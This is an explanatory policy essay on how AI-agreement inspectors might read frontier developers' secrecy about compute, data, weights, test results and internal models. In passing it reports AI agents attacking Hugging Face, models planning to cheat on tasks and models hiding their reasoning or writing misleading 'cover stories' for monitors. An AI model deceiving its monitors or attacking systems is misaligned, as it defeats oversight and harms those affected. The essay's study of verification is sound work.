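# Normal secrecy of frontier AI developers as a baseline for judging non-cooperation

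## What would it mean to judge an AI developer by what it withholds?

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. All of them keep much of their work secret, for commercial, legal and security reasons that would exist even without proposals for an AI treaty. Governments, researchers and recently the companies themselves have proposed agreements to limit or slow the development of the most capable systems. Any such agreement would need a verification body to check that its members comply. This body could be an international agency, another state or an appointed auditor, and it will eventually be refused something it asks for.

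Suppose a data centre operator refuses to let an inspector into one of its halls. The refusal looks suspicious until the inspector learns that every other company in the industry keeps the same kind of hall closed, and did so before the agreement existed. A developer might refuse access to hide a violation, but a developer that is keeping the agreement might also refuse, to protect a trade secret, so the refusal alone does little to distinguish the two. The inspector might learn more by comparing the refusal with a baseline, which is the pattern of disclosure and withholding expected from a developer that is keeping the agreement. It is hard to find a sound baseline, and then to work out how strongly withholding more than the baseline suggests a violation.

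### What goes on behind the door

Developers create a model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A run's size is usually measured by its training compute, the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The final values of the model's internal numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so most developers of the strongest models guard them closely.

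Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, among other things. Often well before any customer sees the model, the developer's staff use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Someone who looks only at released products sees none of this, and the internal use matters more than it once did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), dated a drastic acceleration in AI progress to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

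Little of this work is suspicious in itself, and whether an agreement permits a given piece of it can depend on details that outsiders can't see. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider an agreement that caps the compute of a training run. A forbidden run would use the same chips that serve customers. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be hard to tell the two uses apart by non-invasive measures such as power consumption, at least where a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. They add that a violator could spread a large run over many smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so an inspector can't rely on looking for a single large site.

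Rough arithmetic shows how much a single closed hall could hide. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, a round figure chosen for illustration, and the hall has 2,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The hall performs about 2 × 10^24 operations in a 30-day month, so it would need nearly five months of uninterrupted work to reach the cap. A week of refused access could therefore conceal about 5% of a forbidden run, and half a year could conceal all of it. An inspector kept outside for those six months could not tell whether the hall had been used for a forbidden run or an ordinary chatbot service.

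Other rules would depend on the purpose of the work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. A developer could use the same model and chips to repair a customer's website in the morning and to improve the training code for the model's successor in the afternoon. Only the afternoon's work would count towards such a limit. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to know what staff had asked the model to do, which is the kind of information companies don't show visitors.

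### Withheld from whom?

When judging a developer's compliance, it matters a great deal which audience the developer is withholding information from. The statement "the company won't disclose it" leaves this out.

A developer that publishes information for the public also gives it to competitors, hostile governments and criminals, and cannot take it back. Ajeya Cotra, who works with the evaluation organisation METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that rival companies learn about each other's work mainly through public information, because sharing it privately is so awkward socially and legally. Cotra wants far more published evidence about risk for that reason, but the same fact explains why a law-abiding company would hesitate to publish.

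A regulator, meaning an authority with powers over the developer in its home country, can receive information in confidence that the public does not see. In the United States, for example, a voluntary framework gives the federal government priority access to frontier models. In September 2026 a group of advocates complained to President Trump that the framework itself was confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials could therefore get early access to the models, while citizens could not read the terms of that access. An observer who saw only the public information might conclude that the companies were hiding their models from everyone.

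The verification body is different again, because it may answer to a rival government. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement. A developer might give its own government a full description of a new training method but refuse to show it to the other country's inspectors, and its own government might insist on the refusal. For this reason, several verification proposals aim to let inspectors confirm a narrow fact, such as the size of a training run, without seeing the code or the weights.

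Outside evaluators, as well as foreign states, can check a developer. In his September essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, an outside team with ongoing access much like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the evaluators at Anthropic each get a desk, a badge and a company laptop, and they may publish their findings. Even when evaluators may publish, they see more than their readers do. Cotra describes METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as an attempt to be as open as possible about evidence. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code, and Cotra expects that such investigations will always need some redactions to protect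 intellectual property.

If the verification body can't get a fact, the public doesn't have it either, because anything public is also available to the verification body. But a company that stops publishing a figure may still give it to an inspector every month, so we can't infer that a fact withheld from the public is also withheld from the verification body. Nor can we safely infer what a regulator has from what the verification body has, or vice versa. A home regulator may know things that a foreign inspector never will, and an auditor the company hires may read files that no government has asked for.

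Journalists and researchers mostly observe what a developer withholds from the public, because they are part of that audience. Withholding from the verification body would matter most to an agreement. Secrecy toward the public is evidence of secrecy toward that body only with a further argument for why a developer would withhold from both.

Declining to publish training data also differs from non-cooperation because the public usually has no right to request the data. Non-cooperation here means refusing, delaying or limiting information or access that an agreement entitles someone to request. The opening example of the hall counts as non-cooperation only if the agreement gave the inspector a right to enter it.

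### What could count as evidence

Suppose now that the audience is clear. An observer could still mean quite different things by treating a developer's silence as a warning sign.

If nearly every developer withholds an item, violators and non-violators alike, then learning that one developer withholds it should hardly change anyone's opinion of that developer. This is a problem for the crudest way of judging developers by what they withhold, which is to assume that a developer that won't show the inside of its training operation probably has something to hide.

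A more careful observer would ask whether the developer has departed from the industry norm, meaning what comparable developers disclose. If four companies out of five let an auditor read their training logs, the fifth company's refusal is unusual, but that doesn't make the company a violator. It might have military customers or be recovering from a recent theft, and with so few frontier developers in the world, it may be hard to find comparable ones. The norm can also change. If all five companies close their logs in the same year, comparing them will show nothing unusual about any of them.

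The other possible baseline is the developer's own declared practice, meaning what it has said it will disclose or has regularly disclosed. Anthropic's promise to its embedded evaluators is a concrete example. If Anthropic withdrew their badges or their right to publish, an outsider would know that something had changed and could ask why, without seeing any confidential documents or comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google.

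Judging a developer against the industry norm can give a different result from judging it against its own declared practice. A developer that has never published a certain test result, while all its peers do, departs from the norm without breaking any commitment of its own. If it was instead the only developer publishing the result and then stopped, it would depart from its declared practice but match the rest of the industry.

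Declared practice seems the more promising of the two, since it holds fixed many of the differences that make companies hard to compare. But it only works if the declarations are precise enough to break. Cotra thinks the claims companies now make about loss-of-control risk (the risk that people lose control of AI systems) and how they manage it are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Her criticism is of safety claims in general, and it would not apply to a promise to disclose a named document by a named date. But a company that promises only that "we will share appropriate information" can share less each year without breaking its promise.

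### Agreements and proposals as of December 2026

Several sets of promises could now be used for this kind of comparison. The most prominent in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the same day explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it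 morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board-committee review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

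The dates help outside observers a little, because a company that has announced no roadmap by New Year's Day will have missed a specific promise. But the roadmap is the only item on the list that involves announcing anything, and the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. A signatory could faithfully carry out every step and still tell the public almost nothing new.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is more detailed on disclosure and less so on dates. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", so the commitment covers the stage that outsiders can't see. The wording on outside testing is much softer. Developers will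 support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That last phrase in effect makes the industry norm part of the commitment, so a developer that gives evaluators no more access than it did last year could say it was honouring the text.

Published copies of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and states that the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification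 among the matters that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. The Canadian and Dutch copies both list Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and neither lists the United States, China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the signatories have no common limits on risk.

Frontier companies have also made their own proposals for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Each frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He does not propose to halt training. Anthropic immediately and unconditionally committed to accepting evaluators, and Constantin reports that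 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Because coordination between competitors raises antitrust problems, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver. According to his second essay, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Outsiders have little except the companies' word by which to judge such reports, but embedded evaluators could give them more evidence.

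Cooperation between Washington and Beijing has gone less far. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But an early October article in The Star is headlined *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Treaty proposals come mainly from researchers and range from caps on training compute, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, to a ban on developing superintelligence that might last for decades.

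No binding international agreement that limits AI development is in force. No inspector has a treaty right to enter a developer's data centre, so no developer has yet refused one, and what such a refusal would mean is partly a question about the future. But developers have already made voluntary promises, and some domestic laws already require disclosure. Developers can break either of these now, and anyone who has kept a copy of what they said can see it.

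## What do frontier AI developers routinely withhold, and why?

AI developers withhold a great deal even when they are breaking no agreement, so an observer needs to know what they normally withhold to notice unusual secrecy. The most detailed count of what they withhold comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring exercise led from Stanford University. "Foundation model" is the academic term for a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators.

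Of these indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, chips and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and the other 36 concern what happens once people use it. A company earns a point when its public answer is specific enough. Under the indicator on capabilities, for example, the company has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for, and "text generation" is too vague to count.

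The team approached 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven wrote reports on their own flagship models. The team wrote reports for six more, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, by searching public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then had a week to give a first response, and the exchanges that followed raised the average score by nearly ten points.

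A missing point shows only that the public can't readily find the fact, and a regulator or auditor may still have it. Companies that wrote their own reports also had an advantage, since they could disclose new information in them. On 59% of the input indicators, only those companies scored any points. Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 points out of 34 on inputs, and they might have done better if they had written their own reports. But OpenAI wrote its own report and also scored at most 3.

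The table gives the ordinary reasons for withholding each item. The counts come from Wan and colleagues and describe practice in mid-2025, when the flagship models included Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

| Item | Ordinary reasons for withholding it | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final training run | Competition | 2 |
| Compute including experiments | Competition | 2 |
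| Compute provider | Competition | 9 |
| Total cost of the model | Competition | 2 |
| Size of the training data | Trade secrets | 5 |
| Main sources of licensed data | Copyright suits, trade secrets | 1 |
| Model weights | Theft, misuse, lost revenue | 5 |
| Detailed architecture | Competition | 5 |
| Code to train and run the model | Competition | 1 |
| Reasoning traces, to end users | Copying by rivals | At least 3 |
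| Results of capability tests | Few, since good results help sales | 12 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Unclear; companies may not measure it | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | Misuse, legal liability | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | Misuse | 1 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | Security | 8 |
| Unreleased models and their internal use | Competition, unfinished safety work | Not scored |

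One passage of the paper reports that 9 of 14 companies named their compute provider, but the sample has 13 companies. The breakdown elsewhere in the paper, six established firms and three start-ups, confirms the figure of nine.

### Training compute

Only IBM and Writer, a company that builds models for businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Neither competes to build the most capable model. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to outside estimates, disclose the least about it.

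By December 2026 the situation at the frontier was no better. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an analysis for the statistics site Our World in Data, calls on companies to publish the compute used for each model. The site charts training compute using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks more than 3,700 models, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* marks whether each figure came from the developer or was estimated by Epoch. Ritchie (2026), one of Bachler's co-authors, reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that none of the leading models has a figure from its developer. About half of all the models are missing from the chart because researchers can't even estimate their compute, and that includes almost every leading model of the past year.

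Existing estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP and researchers estimated that a new model had used exactly that much. With a 30-fold error in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could tell from the estimate whether the developer had kept to the cap.

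Google gave the index team an unusually full explanation of why it won't publish the number. It said that FLOP figures "along with parameters" could show competitors how it works, when it also has to describe the model's architecture and summarise its training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose final values are the weights. Models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb connects the three quantities:

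training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters that learns from 10^13 tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival who knows any two of these quantities can work out the third, and so learn how the developer balanced model size against the amount of data, but a rival who knows only the compute can't work out the other two. Google's argument therefore seems much stronger against publishing everything than against publishing the compute figure alone.

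Rivals could still learn something from the single figure. Bachler wants it published because it would help show how much AI progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Only growth in compute depends on things that are slow to build, like chip factories and power stations, so if most progress came from better methods, it could continue very quickly. But a competitor could also use the figure to see whether a strong new model came from a bigger training run or from a technique worth looking for.

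Two other possible excuses look weak. Companies already need the data for reporting to regulators, as Ritchie points out, so they can't say they would have to collect it first. A reader objected under Ritchie's post that companies might count operations in different ways, but Google declined to give the number even though it told the index team that it endorses a counting method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

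Some companies that withhold their training compute publish enough for others to estimate it. Meta scored no point for compute, but it disclosed that pre-training, the long first stage of training, took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for its Llama 4 models. If each chip performed between 2 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total was between about 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, while some of Epoch's are uncertain by a factor of 30.

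Spending figures are less helpful. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that company-wide total doesn't show how much went into any one model.

### Training data

Developers disclose even less about the make-up of their data than about compute. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of the five points for describing the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages and subjects. Only IBM named the main sources it had licensed, although the press has widely reported deals between AI companies and publishers.

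A developer that lists its training data sources may give copyright owners evidence to use against it in court. Anthropic settled Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues think that continuing litigation discourages the industry from describing its data. Developers also treat how they choose, clean and mix data as valuable know-how. Google added a security reason, which is that attackers who knew where it gathers text could plant material there to distort the model (data poisoning).

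Confidentiality clauses in licensing deals can't explain much of the silence. The index team would generally have awarded the point to a company that clearly described a contractual obligation not to answer, but most companies didn't claim to have one.

Companies also differ in which facts about their data they withhold. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earned 92% of the points for explaining how it acquired its data and none for describing the data's size or contents. Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed the size but earned only 17% on acquisition. If one risk explained most of the secrecy, we would expect companies to withhold the same facts. The differences may come partly from where each company operates and who might sue it, but they suggest that companies have a good deal of choice about what to withhold.

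Some small developers have published usable descriptions of their training data. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes a review of five public data summaries of the kind that European law now requires. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. This is good evidence that writing a summary doesn't take great resources, but weaker evidence about the legal risk of publishing one, because a small open-source team is a much less attractive target for a lawsuit than OpenAI.

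### Weights and architecture

The index team groups developers by whether they release their models' weights. An open-weight developer lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machines. A closed-weight developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model, usually through an app or an API (a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model). In the 2025 sample, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta had open-weight flagship models. The other eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, had closed-weight ones.

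The reasons for keeping weights closed are probably the easiest to defend. A competitor with a copy gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it, and customers with a copy may stop paying for access. Someone with harmful aims can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall the copy or see what it is doing. A developer that publishes its weights therefore loses control of the model, which doesn't happen when it publishes a compute figure.

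Developers that release a model's weights no longer have a reason to hide its architecture, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters and see how they fit together. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), five companies disclosed a detailed architecture, and the category scores imply that they were the same five that released their weights. The index gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size.

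Open weights also let outsiders count a model's parameters, which is one of the two numbers they need to estimate training compute. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta disclosed the other number, the size of their training data, so researchers can use the rule of thumb above to make a rough estimate for the main stage of training. For most closed models, neither number is public. Judging a developer's secrecy by counting unanswered questions is therefore risky, because a fact that DeepSeek doesn't state may be easy to calculate, while the same fact about an OpenAI model isn't.

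Developers that release a model's weights still withhold a lot. Others can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, how many experiments failed first, or how the developer ran the later stages of training. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that would let others train its model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, arguably the best-known open-weight developers, all finished in the lower half of the index.

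Training methods fall between the two. Roughly half of the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each. From such a description, an inspector might learn that a developer used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but not which tasks or rewards made the training work. Rivals would most want those details, and so might an inspector enforcing a limit on AI that improves AI.

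### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to many pages for a hard problem and sometimes shows a model planning to cheat on a task. Safety staff read the traces, often with another model's help, to catch such behaviour.

Reasoning traces can also help rivals train their own models. A rival can send a strong model thousands of hard questions, collect its worked solutions and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a process called distillation that doesn't require the original weights. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

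Practice varied in the 2025 index. At least three companies, Anthropic, AI21 Labs and IBM, met the indicator for making these intermediate steps available to end users, because they earned every point in the group that includes it. Wan and colleagues don't report how many companies met it in total.

Developers have been more willing to share traces in private. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. The fear of distillation explains this arrangement well, because an evaluator who reads a few hundred traces under an agreement doesn't threaten the business, while a public interface would let competitors gather millions.

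An inspector might learn less from reasoning traces in future, even with full access. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites people familiar with the companies' internal debates who say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. The developer could then lack information that an inspector wants, and not supplying it wouldn't be withholding.

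### Test results

Companies publish tests that make their models look good more readily than tests that make them look dangerous. Of the 13 companies in the index, all but Midjourney published capability results when they released their models, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk results. These results usually appear in a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

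The risk of misuse is a sound reason to withhold some details, but it justifies withholding a test's contents much more than its result. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a dangerous virus. A complete record would contain the questions, the model's best answers and an expert's corrections, which together come close to a set of instructions. The developer can publish the overall score, and perhaps a description of how it ran the test, without that danger.

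Wan and colleagues suggest a more self-interested reason for the gap. Capability results help sell the model, whereas a published risk can become evidence in a lawsuit by someone the model later harms. Companies also seem reluctant to show whether their safeguards work. Eight listed the protections they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well those protections worked.

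Even the published scores are hard to check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. None of the 13 companies disclosed train-test overlap, which is how many of the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well from memory. A company earned this point only if it measured the overlap and published the result, so a zero may mean that it never checked. Cotra sees a similar problem with alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has improved its model's behaviour or only trained the model to do well on the tests.

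Once a model is in use, the developer also learns what people do with it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review of more than 150 documents from 13 organisations, finds more public information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. It still finds no good public evidence on how often harms and serious incidents occur. It also notes that companies increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this.

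### Unreleased models and their use inside the company

A developer normally has at least one model that the public hasn't seen. Google told the index team that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outsiders, then offer it to a small share of its users before a full release. Companies keep these models secret because they don't want to announce a product before it works or show competitors what is coming. Nine of the 13 companies published some kind of roadmap for future models or features, but a roadmap can leave out what the company is already running.

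By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the matter who spoke to Mills. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

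Outsiders have mostly learned of unreleased models from what the models did. Mills recounts that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The public had no system card to consult before either event, since developers usually publish one when they release a model.

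Internal-only use would therefore remove a lot of information without anyone breaking a promise. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, so a company that judges a powerful model too dangerous to sell and uses it only for its own research might publish none. That might be a responsible decision about customers, but an observer would see only a long gap between releases, which could equally mean the company had slowed down. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility extends to how it uses models itself.

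Anthropic has begun to publish some figures about that use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It also gives a snapshot of each at Anthropic. The company had earned no points on compute in the 2025 index.

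Developers may allow a conclusion to be published but withhold much of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

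Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This partly reflects the usual wish to protect a lead, but it may also reflect a concern for safety, since a company that fears a race has some reason not to publish information that would help others go faster. An outsider can't separate the two motives, and Anthropic may well have both. METR had kept the right to disclose whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

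In the earlier pilot assessment of four companies, by contrast, METR reported that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted explicitly. A difference in subject would explain this more simply than the companies growing more protective between March and October, though that is also possible. The pilot dealt with AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, while the October assessment dealt with how fast a company can improve its product.

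METR's reviews of Anthropic's published risk reports give a little information about which internal results stay private. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey about the use of its models. METR had also seen a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. None of this sounds like material for a weapon, and much of it is ordinary management information that a car maker or a drug company wouldn't publish either.

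This information can affect the verdict on a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, which a member of the public trying to decide between METR and Anthropic would not have.

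### How much of this secrecy is necessary?

Wan and colleagues accept that lawsuits and competition push developers towards secrecy about inputs, but argue that these pressures can't explain why companies differ so much. They conclude that "organizational choice" is a core factor, because IBM earned every available point on inputs while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on information sharing, with marks from B+ to D-.

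Outside IBM, secrecy about what is in the training data is nearly universal. The 2025 paper overstates the variation between companies when it says that, even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, every large group of input indicators has one company at 0% and another at 90%. Its scores support this for data acquisition and compute, but the highest remaining score for data properties is Writer's 40%.

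It is also hard to draw lessons for frontier developers from the openness of companies like IBM and Writer. IBM reported a total cost of $10 million for one of its Granite 3 models, and Writer reported $7–8 million for its own. Anthropic's compute bill for a single quarter of 2026 was about a thousand times larger, although it covered all of the company's work. Rivals have much more to gain from Anthropic's methods than from Writer's. IBM and Writer also sell mainly to businesses, which may demand to know where a model's data came from before they will use it, so disclosure helps them win customers. Their openness shows that a company can publish these facts and survive, but OpenAI might lose more by doing so.

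Looking at cases where a single company changes its answer avoids this problem, and model security is a good example. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, in some cases because the index team had asked. The two samples differ, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, some companies that had kept quiet about security, where secrecy seems natural, later found that they could describe their measures. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, even though both cite security when they decline to answer other questions.

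Companies also differ in how specifically they explain their refusals. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, calling the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". That may be true of all 27, but readers can't tell from it which disclosures would hurt the company. Google declined on 30 indicators and in some cases, such as compute and data poisoning, gave a particular danger as its reason, which outsiders can at least challenge.

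The case for secrecy looks strongest for model weights and the contents of weapons-related tests. It is fairly strong for the best models' raw reasoning traces and training methods. Secrecy about data sources protects companies from a real legal risk, but that leaves open whether the public should want them protected. The case looks weakest for the amount of compute used to train a finished model, because companies already calculate it and the number reveals little by itself.

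Even secrecy that is only a preference is not a sign of a violation. OpenAI published neither its compute nor its data sources in 2025, when there was no agreement to violate, and it would presumably prefer to keep withholding both under one. The difference between preference and necessity matters more to people drafting an agreement. They could reasonably require a developer to report the compute of each training run to the verification body in confidence. But even a fully compliant developer would object to a demand to copy its weights, especially if it suspected the inspectors of spying for a rival state.

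## When does withholding tell an observer anything?

A developer's silence is evidence of a violation only if violators are silent more often than developers that keep the agreement. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer is breaking an agreement, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after a new observation:

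posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the developer is breaking the agreement than if it is keeping it:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if violating) ÷ P(observation if complying)

Suppose that every compliant developer withholds its training code, and every violator does too. The probability of withholding is then 100% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer should not change their belief. The violator's guilty reason for withholding makes no difference, because the observer sees only that the code was withheld. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls a signal neutral if it leaves every possible prior belief unchanged, and shows that this happens only when the signal is equally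 probable whatever the truth is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured how often violators of an AI agreement withhold things. The observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a given developer is in violation, and might then see any of four things.

| Observation | Probability if violating | Probability if complying | Likelihood ratio | Chance of violation afterwards |
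|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds its training compute | 100% | 85% (11 of 13) | 1.18 | 5.9% |
| Developer departs from its declared practice | 40% | 10% | 4 | 17.4% |
| The same departure, when compliant developers often depart | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 6.6% |
| Developer does not depart | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 3.4% |

In the transparency index's 2025 count, 11 of 13 companies withheld their compute. They had no agreement to break, so they can stand in for compliant developers. At that rate, even if every violator withholds its compute, withholding raises the observer's suspicion by less than one percentage point. This overstates the increase for frontier developers, because the two companies that disclosed the figure, IBM and Writer, don't compete at the frontier. If no compliant frontier developer publishes the figure and every violator also withholds it, the ratio is 1 and withholding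 gives the observer no reason to change their suspicion.

An observer learns more when a developer departs from its declared practice. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 50 are violators. Over a year, 20 of the violators (40%) and 95 of the compliant developers (10%) depart from what they said they would disclose. Violators therefore account for 17.4% of the 115 departures, more than three times their 5% share of all developers, but about five departures in six still come from compliant developers.

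If compliant developers depart 30% of the time instead, perhaps because a wave of lawsuits has made every company's lawyers nervous, they account for 285 departures and violators still account for 20. A departure is then almost no evidence of a violation, even though the violators' behavior hasn't changed.

The behaviour of compliant developers limits how high the ratio can be. If 10% of them depart, the ratio can't exceed 10, even if every violator departs, so an observer who starts with a 5% chance of violation can't end up above 34.5%. Reaching even odds from 5% would take a ratio of 19, which is possible only if no more than about 5.3% of compliant developers depart. Learning why compliant developers change their disclosures is therefore useful, and probably easier than learning how violators behave.

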